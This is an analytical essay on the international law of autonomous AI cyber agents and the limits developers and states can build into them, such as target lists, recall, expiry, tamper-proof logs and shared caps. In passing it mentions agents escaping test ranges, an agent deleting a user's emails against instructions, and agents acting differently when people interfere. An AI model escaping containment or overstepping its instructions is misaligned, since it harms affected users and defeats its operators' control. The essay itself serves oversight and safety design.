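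The strategy supports using agentic AI for both network defence and disruption, which differ quite a lot in law. Defenders can stay on their own network, where almost anything they do is lawful, but disruption usually happens on someone else's. Just Security argues that offensive operations using agents will need technical, legal and policy guardrails against loss of control and unintended escalation, and criticises the strategy for not addressing the problem.

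By 2016, according to Deeks, an automated defence system called Tutelage was inspecting three million packets of data per second on an unclassified US Defense Department network. The National Security Agency reportedly worked on a system that would go further and launch counterattacks by itself.

Stroppa lists Australia, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan and Russia among the other governments researching autonomous cyber defence. A NATO research group set up in 2016 designed agents that would hide in a friendly network, watch for enemy malware and destroy it. Such an agent could operate entirely within the defender's own networks, which makes it much easier to justify than one that follows an attacker abroad. Japan's newer policy of entering and neutralising attackers' systems raises harder questions about attribution and proportionality.

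### Oversight by legislatures

Many constitutions give the legislature a say before a country goes to war, but they usually let the government repel a sudden attack on its own. Automated defence fits easily into that exception. Many of these rules also cover sending troops, which automated defence rarely involves. In France, the government must tell the National Assembly about a military intervention abroad within three days and needs its approval to continue beyond four months. An exchange between agents could end long before the three days are up.

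In 2018 Congress authorised the US military to disrupt systematic cyber campaigns by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Deeks points out that the statute may restrain autonomous agents, because the president or the defence secretary must first determine that one of those four is responsible. But a president could claim constitutional authority to act without the statute. Naming four countries also gives others a reason to make their attacks look as if they came from one of them.

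The military must also tell congressional committees within 48 hours about certain operations with a medium or high risk of retaliation, detection or collateral effects. Agents could do a great deal of damage in that time. It is also unclear whether the committees would receive one notice or thousands if an agent disabled 4,000 servers under a single order. Either way, they would learn little about the hospital.

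Legislators may struggle even to learn the rules under which an agent operates. Congress spent months trying to see the classified presidential memorandum on approving offensive cyber operations. Smaller parliaments have fewer resources. Hungary's defence committee had a budget of €4,000 in 2004, too little to buy much advice on machine learning. After a cyber exchange, legislators would depend on logs held by the executive, and journalists would have no battlefield to visit.

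Deeks sees a possible benefit for decision-making within governments. Military lawyers usually advise commanders during operations, without consulting other ministries. With an autonomous agent, someone has to decide before deployment what counts as a proportionate response and which targets are off limits, and foreign and justice ministries could insist on taking part. A legislature could not intervene at 02:03, but it could ask to see the agent's instructions and ask why they allowed it to act abroad after the port had recovered.

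## What limits developers should build into cyber agents

Developers decide much of what an agent can do before any official writes its instructions. If the software that flooded the hospital's server had been unable to flood foreign machines, nobody in A's government would have needed to forbid it from doing so. The rules on force, intervention and sovereignty bind states and don't directly govern what a software company builds, but a developer can turn many of the restrictions on its government customers into limits on the product.

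### What each developer controls

Laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell general models that people use for tasks as different as tax advice and security testing. A laboratory decides who gets access and trains the model to refuse certain requests. If it hosts the model, it can also monitor accounts and close them. It loses most of its control if it publishes the model's weights. It usually can't tell whether a user who wants to break into a network has the owner's permission.

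Companies that make offensive tools for states know more about their customers than other developers do. They can build in a list of permitted targets, an expiry date and a log, but a spy agency is unlikely to tell them whom it plans to attack.

Keeping an autonomous defence product lawful is simple if the vendor leaves out every function that reaches beyond the customer's network, and very hard otherwise. Haataja argues that offensive agents are easier to keep lawful than automatic hack-backs, because developers often build an offensive agent for one operation and can work out its expected effects in advance. A hack-back agent has to respond to an attack that nobody has seen yet. He adds that AI makes offensive agents less predictable too.

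### Limits that follow from the legal tests

| Limit | Legal reason | Who can best build it in |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on listed networks in listed countries | Unauthorised entry breaches sovereignty for the African Union, and harmful effects do for most other states | Makers of offensive tools |
| Don't stop a system or delete data without approval | Either can breach sovereignty, and some states would call a serious outage force | All developers |
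| Don't make copies beyond the listed machines | A state can foresee damage in third countries, as with NotPetya | Makers of offensive tools |
| Leave hospitals, power, elections and emergency response teams alone | UN norms from 2015 protect critical infrastructure and response teams, and several states treat serious harm to such services as intervention or force | All developers |
| Cap the total effects of a campaign | Small operations may add up to a breach | Makers of offensive tools |
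| Ask a person before acting outside the defender's network | The conditions for countermeasures depend on facts that the agent may lack | Defence vendors |
| Expire on a set date and obey a recall order | A countermeasure must end once the other state complies | Makers of offensive tools, defence vendors |
| Record every instruction and action | Investigators need to know who gave the orders and what the agent did | All developers |
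| Test in conditions that match those of use | A state may be responsible for harm that it should have foreseen | All developers |

Haataja recommends rigorous testing, software that erases itself after a set time, and limits on where it can spread. An August 2026 Just Security article about American companies that may run AI operations for the government adds real-time monitoring, shutdown controls, tamper-proof logs and a narrower set of targets.

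The list of permitted networks should name particular machines. The agent should also check a machine's location before each action, because cloud companies move data between countries. If it can't tell where a server is, it should treat the server as off-limits. This will sometimes block lawful actions, but that is a reasonable trade-off for not entering the wrong country.

Developers should enforce the list outside the model, because an agent can lose track of an instruction, as the agent that deleted a user's emails did. A separate program that checks every connection against the list doesn't depend on the agent's memory. Similar products already exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA platform, announced in September, that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave.

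A campaign cap only works if all copies of the agent share it. In the earlier example, an agent halted 4,000 firms for six hours each, or 24,000 firm-hours in total. A limit of six hours per firm would have allowed the whole campaign, while a shared cap of 500 firm-hours would have stopped it after 83 firms. Each copy also has to reserve its hours before it acts. Otherwise, 4,000 copies that start at the same time would all find the total at zero and go ahead. The law doesn't set the cap, so officials have to choose it, probably making it much lower for pharmacies than for haulage companies.

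Expiry and recall cover different failures. A recall order is useless if the agent has lost contact with its operator, but an expiry date still works. However, an agent that erases itself may also erase the evidence of what it did, so it should send its log to the operator as it goes.

States will more readily agree to record what their cyber agents do than to disclose it. A spy agency won't let its agent reveal who sent it, but the agency can keep a sealed log internally. States have less reason to conceal a defensive agent. In the hospital example, if A's agent had signed its traffic, B's duty officer would have known whom to call.

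### Why testing isn't enough

Suppose a developer runs an agent 3,000 times in independent tests and it never deletes anything it shouldn't. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true rate of such deletions is below about one in 1,000 runs. A state that launches 4,000 copies could still expect up to about four of them.

The developer would need about 234,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that 4,000 copies have a 95% chance of causing no deletions. If each run cost $168, as on the Zero Energy range, the computing would cost about $39 million. Blocking the agent from deleting data is far cheaper, but the block must also cover overwriting and encryption, which can destroy data just as well.

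Tests still matter for harm that no simple block can prevent, such as an outage that lasts longer than planned. They should include people who try to repair the system while the agent is working, because the agent may behave differently when someone interferes. AISI's ranges had no such people. Just Security also recommends highly secure test networks, which is sensible after the summer's escapes.

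### The UN norms on protected targets

Two of the eleven voluntary norms that UN experts agreed on in 2015 concern targets. Under one, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. Under the other, a state should not harm another country's authorised emergency response teams, which handle serious cyber incidents, or use such teams for malicious activity abroad.

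The norm on infrastructure is weaker than it looks. It covers only activity that is already unlawful, so a state that thinks a brief outage is lawful can say the norm doesn't apply. Each state also decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. Hospitals and power grids are obvious choices, but the United States added election systems only in January 2017.

A developer can avoid both problems by excluding these targets. In another article in Just Security, researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urge states to affirm that existing norms apply to autonomous agents. They also want states to promise not to use such agents against the systems that control nuclear weapons. Those systems would be a sensible addition to the list of excluded targets.

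Excluding hospitals outright gives attackers a reason to work through hospital computers, though the defender can still block the traffic on its own networks and ask the hospital's country for help. Hospitals are also hard for an agent to recognise, since many rent servers from the same cloud companies as other organisations. A list of permitted machines therefore protects hospitals better than a list of forbidden ones.

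### Rules for an electricity company's agent

Suppose that a government agency runs an agent to defend the state-owned electricity company. Its rules could be fairly short:

1. On the office network, block traffic, suspend accounts and isolate computers without asking.
2. Ask the duty engineer before changing any machine that controls the power supply.
3. Outside the company's network, only send messages to the owner of the attacking machine and to the emergency response team in its country.
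4. If that fails, ask a named official for permission to do more. Give the evidence, the machine's location, what else depends on it and what is unknown. Treat silence as a refusal.
5. With permission, enter or interrupt only the named machine, for at most 30 minutes, and leave its data intact. Never do this to a hospital, power company, election body or emergency response team.
6. Stop when the permission expires, when the official withdraws it, when the link to the official fails, or when interruptions across the whole campaign reach two hours.
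7. Write every step to a log that the agent can't change.

Rules 4 to 6 make sense only because a state runs the agent. Private companies have no right of their own to take countermeasures, so a vendor that sells them the same product should remove those rules and every function that acts abroad.

The rules work well against an ordinary break-in. At 03:00, an intruder uses a stolen password to enter the billing system and starts to encrypt customer records. The agent suspends the account and isolates eleven computers without interrupting the power supply. The traffic comes from a university server in a neighbouring country, so the agent writes to the university and to that country's response team, which takes the server offline at 03:50. Each of the agent's steps is lawful whether the intruder is a criminal or a spy, so nobody has to find out which.

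The law is much less helpful if the agent finds dormant code in the controls of three substations. The code contacts a server in another country every six hours and has done no damage. Haataja considers a similar discovery by an imaginary defence agent called Chaos during tension between two states. He thinks letting Chaos use force automatically in anticipation of an attack would be extremely problematic, partly because the victim may be able to solve the problem by deleting the code.

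Rule 2 handles that part. The agent asks the engineer, who removes the code. But the foreign server may show which other companies have the same code in their controls, so the agent asks the official for permission to enter it and look. The official's lawyer finds that the answer depends on which government is right:

| View of sovereignty | May the official let the agent look? | May the official let it disable the server? |
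|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, because spying doesn't breach sovereignty | Probably not, because the dormant code caused no significant harm and so gave no ground for a countermeasure |
| African Union | No, unless looking is itself part of a lawful countermeasure | Possibly, because the code was a breach if a state put it there |

Each view allows roughly what the other forbids, and no court has chosen between them. Under the rules, the agent waits, which avoids legal trouble but may leave other companies exposed. The official could ask the server's host country to examine it, unless that country is the main suspect. After that, the decision is political, and better rules wouldn't change that.

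### Restricted release and laboratory rules

Some limits already exist. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic first gave access through Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded access to another 150 organisations in fifteen countries in June. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar models.

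This limits who can use the model but barely addresses what they may do to a foreign network. Organisations outside the group benefit only once they install fixes published by their software suppliers. The fixes can also help attackers, as exploit_agent showed. The head start also seems to have been short, given how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was doing in AISI's tests by May.

OpenAI ties its safeguards to ratings of what a model can do. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. According to the Just Security article by the institute's researchers, this means it could develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher rating, "Critical".

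Such ratings measure capability, but most of the legal tests depend on effects and purpose. A much weaker model could still help a state delete another country's pension records. OpenAI's practice of approving users for its more permissive version is useful because it leaves a record of who had access.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial tools for breaking into devices and networks, such as spyware. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary, and 27 countries have signed it. The code recommends that governments license exports only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose, record who authorised each use, and prevent tools from leaking. It mentions time limits only as one example of a principle that states might adopt. It cites five of the 2015 UN norms, but not the two that protect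 critical infrastructure and emergency response teams from attack.

Fourteen governments added guidelines for companies on 11 November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the guidelines ask companies to vet customers, build technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) adds that the guidelines recommend continuously monitoring who can use the tools. Access Now, a digital rights group, says civil society had argued for more, including mandatory kill switches.

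So far the process seems to have changed little. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) describes a study that found little evidence that any signatory had changed how it handles these tools. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, notes that the code has no way to hold states to their commitments, and that Israel and India, where important vendors are based, have not joined. The process also excludes tools that governments develop themselves, so it would not cover an agent built inside a military cyber unit.

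Procurement is probably the best way to get these limits adopted. Governments buy many of these tools and license their export, and the code encourages them to exclude irresponsible vendors. If several large buyers refused any agent without an expiry date and a log, vendors would soon include both.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on states, but their reviewers would need the developer's test results, so the developer has another reason to keep them.

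The duty is a poor fit for agents that operate below the use-of-force threshold. The Protocol is about armed conflict, and a government can argue that an agent that copies files or interrupts payments isn't a weapon. But if the government does review the agent, the reviewer could also consider sovereignty and intervention, because the article refers to any rule of international law that applies to that government. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, although its armed forces review new weapons as a matter of policy.

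A second difficulty is that an agent may change after the review. A missile stays much the same for years, but an operator can replace an agent's underlying model overnight. The state should repeat at least part of the review after such a change, and perhaps also when it gives an agent a much broader goal.

Nayak and colleagues want mandatory reviews of autonomous cyber weapons. A panel with an independent AI-governance expert and a specialist in the law of armed conflict would conduct them, and states would deposit the findings with the International Committee of the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon being ready. Independent reviewers would help, but few governments are likely to disclose descriptions of their secret tools.

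### The American contractor programme

The presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (August 2026), which covers private cyber operations, contains several of the limits in the table. The programme's two directors must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack. A company that finds it has gone beyond its approval must stop and report this immediately. The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

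The memorandum's weak point is that its specific limit is too high. It requires the programme to respect the country's international obligations in general, but the specific limit applies only to operations that amount to a use of force, so it doesn't cover one that breaches only sovereignty or the rule on intervention. The memorandum's examples of unintended targets are all Americans, or systems that Americans control or that are in the United States, so a company might not realise that it should also report hitting a Norwegian clinic.

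The public text doesn't specify how many systems one approved operation may include. If a single package can cover 4,000 servers, the directors may approve it in writing while knowing little about any one server.

### Putting legal judgement into software

The most common objection to coded limits is that the law is too vague. Haataja says that deciding whether something is an armed attack involves political and strategic considerations that nobody can program in advance. This is a good reason not to ask an agent whether its operation is coercive. The limits in the table mostly depend on simpler facts, such as whether a machine is on the list or an approval has expired. Lawyers settle the vague legal questions beforehand, when they write the list. Where they can't, as with the dormant code, the agent passes the question to a person.

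Nayak and colleagues try to turn more of the judgement into numbers. They score how well a state understands its system (*U*), can predict its actions (*P*), can override it (*O*), has time to intervene (*T*) and can audit it afterwards (*A*), each from 0 to 1. The total is:

Score = 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

The pass mark derives from two rules of armed conflict: attackers must distinguish civilian from military targets, and they must not cause excessive civilian harm. It rises with the probability that the target is civilian, and is 0.875 when that probability is 85% and 0.98 when it is 100%. Stuxnet scores 0.44 and Volt Typhoon 0.66, while an imaginary, well-governed defensive system scores 0.91. Even that system would fail against a target that is certainly civilian, which supports excluding hospitals and power companies.

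The five questions are good, but the score's precision is misleading. Nayak and colleagues say the weights are illustrative, and no court has adopted their ratio for acceptable harm. The pass mark also comes from the law of armed conflict, so meeting it doesn't show whether a peacetime operation breaches sovereignty.

Blycha and colleagues propose checking legal rules while an agent runs. Their system would register each agent to an identified person or organisation and give it a machine-readable legal instrument. Software would check the agent's acts against that instrument and the law in force at the time, and the person responsible could revoke the agent's authority. This could work well for a rule like "no action after Friday". But the software can't determine which view of sovereignty is correct, and a spy agency is unlikely to enter its cyber agents in an independent registry.

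### Whether the strictest reading is the safest

States disagree about what the law prohibits, which makes it hard to choose a limit even when software could enforce it. One proposal is that developers should follow the strictest reading shared by a sizeable group of states, then add a margin. An agent built this way would treat any unauthorised entry as a breach, as the African Union does.

Following the strict reading suits defence vendors, whose products can do most of their work on domestic networks. It also suits laboratories that serve the general public, since ordinary customers have no legitimate reason to enter a foreign ministry's network. But it would put most makers of offensive tools out of business, because their customers buy the tools to spy. These makers could follow the strict reading for everything except copying information, and require customers to take responsibility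 for the copying in writing.

A broad definition of what breaches sovereignty restricts an agent's own conduct, but it also gives the agent more grounds to retaliate, because it makes more of what other states do wrongful. A cautious developer should therefore apply a broad definition to the agent's own actions and a narrow one to the other side's. In the case of the dormant code, the agent would neither enter the server nor treat the code as grounds for a countermeasure. Using two definitions is inconsistent as legal theory, but it is the safest approach when nobody knows which view a court would take.

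The margin should depend on how far the agent overshoots in tests. If its outages last up to four times as long as planned, and lawyers are comfortable with six hours, the operator should plan for no more than 90 minutes.

### Rivals that ignore the limits

Rival states and criminals may use agents without any of these limits. A state must still meet its own obligations, but it could lose to less careful opponents.

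How much a state would lose by accepting a limit depends on the limit. Some limits protect the state that uses them. The United States and Britain attributed NotPetya to Russia, and the malware spread to Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. If the attribution is right, a ban on uncontrolled copying would have helped Russia too. A state would lose little by requiring human approval in an intrusion that takes hours. Excluding power companies would be a sacrifice for a state that wants to threaten a rival's grid, although the norm against damaging critical infrastructure is supposed to discourage that threat.

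Open-weight models weaken the limits laboratories place on hosted models, because an attacker can switch to an open model when a hosted one refuses to help with an intrusion. Refusals and restricted access still help if the open model is less capable, but the benefit shrinks as open models improve. A laboratory should treat restricted release as a way to give defenders time, and judge it by how many flaws defenders fix before similar models become widely available.

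### Staying just beneath the limit

A coded threshold can also become a target. If an agent may interrupt a system for six hours, its operators may start to regard six hours as normal, and planners may design whole campaigns around it. A single overall score makes a threshold easier to target. Under Nayak and colleagues' formula, a system that scores perfectly on everything except override, where it gets only 0.60, still scores 0.88 overall and passes the 0.875 threshold. They acknowledge this and say that reviewers must also check each part separately. They warn that a system built to sit just above a threshold will fall below it when someone else scores it.

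Separate limits are harder to game, because a good log can't make up for a missing recall function. The shared campaign cap also stops operators from repeating a small permitted outage 4,000 times. But a state can still set out to do as much harm as the limits allow. No software setting can prevent that, so the official who approves an operation should have to write down its purpose.

If a state publishes its cap on disruption, rivals learn how much to expect and may adopt the figure as an acceptable level. But outsiders can't check that a secret cap exists. The state could publish the kinds of limit it uses and show the numbers only to a parliamentary committee.

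### When the customer rejects the limits

A government may refuse a developer's conditions. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

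The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Neither of Anthropic's conditions was about sovereignty or intervention, but the ruling matters here because a developer that can recall an agent, or change what it refuses to do, has that kind of influence. The armed forces' concern is fair, since they can't depend on software that a supplier might switch off during an operation. For agents used by governments, the state should therefore control the recall function, preferably through an office outside the unit that runs the agent.

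The developer can still refuse to sell, but this may achieve little if other companies are willing to. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in May, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's position is less clear-cut than the lawsuit suggests. The August Just Security article cites reporting from June that the company was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations.

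Governments can also override a developer by restricting access to its models, as the US government did when its June export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that a single state can abruptly change who has access to these models, regardless of the developer's safety policy.

The government has a better claim than its supplier to decide questions of law. The state is responsible if its agent breaks international law, and it may know secret facts that the supplier doesn't. But an agency that promises to use an agent only lawfully will also interpret any disputed rule itself, usually in secret and with an interest in the result. The Just Security articles propose that senior officials authorise the riskiest operations and certify the AI systems involved, and that congressional committees be told of each certification decision.

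A legislature could go further and require an expiry date, a log and a shared campaign cap in every cyber agent that the government buys or builds. This would prevent companies from winning contracts by leaving these limits out, and agencies from negotiating them away.
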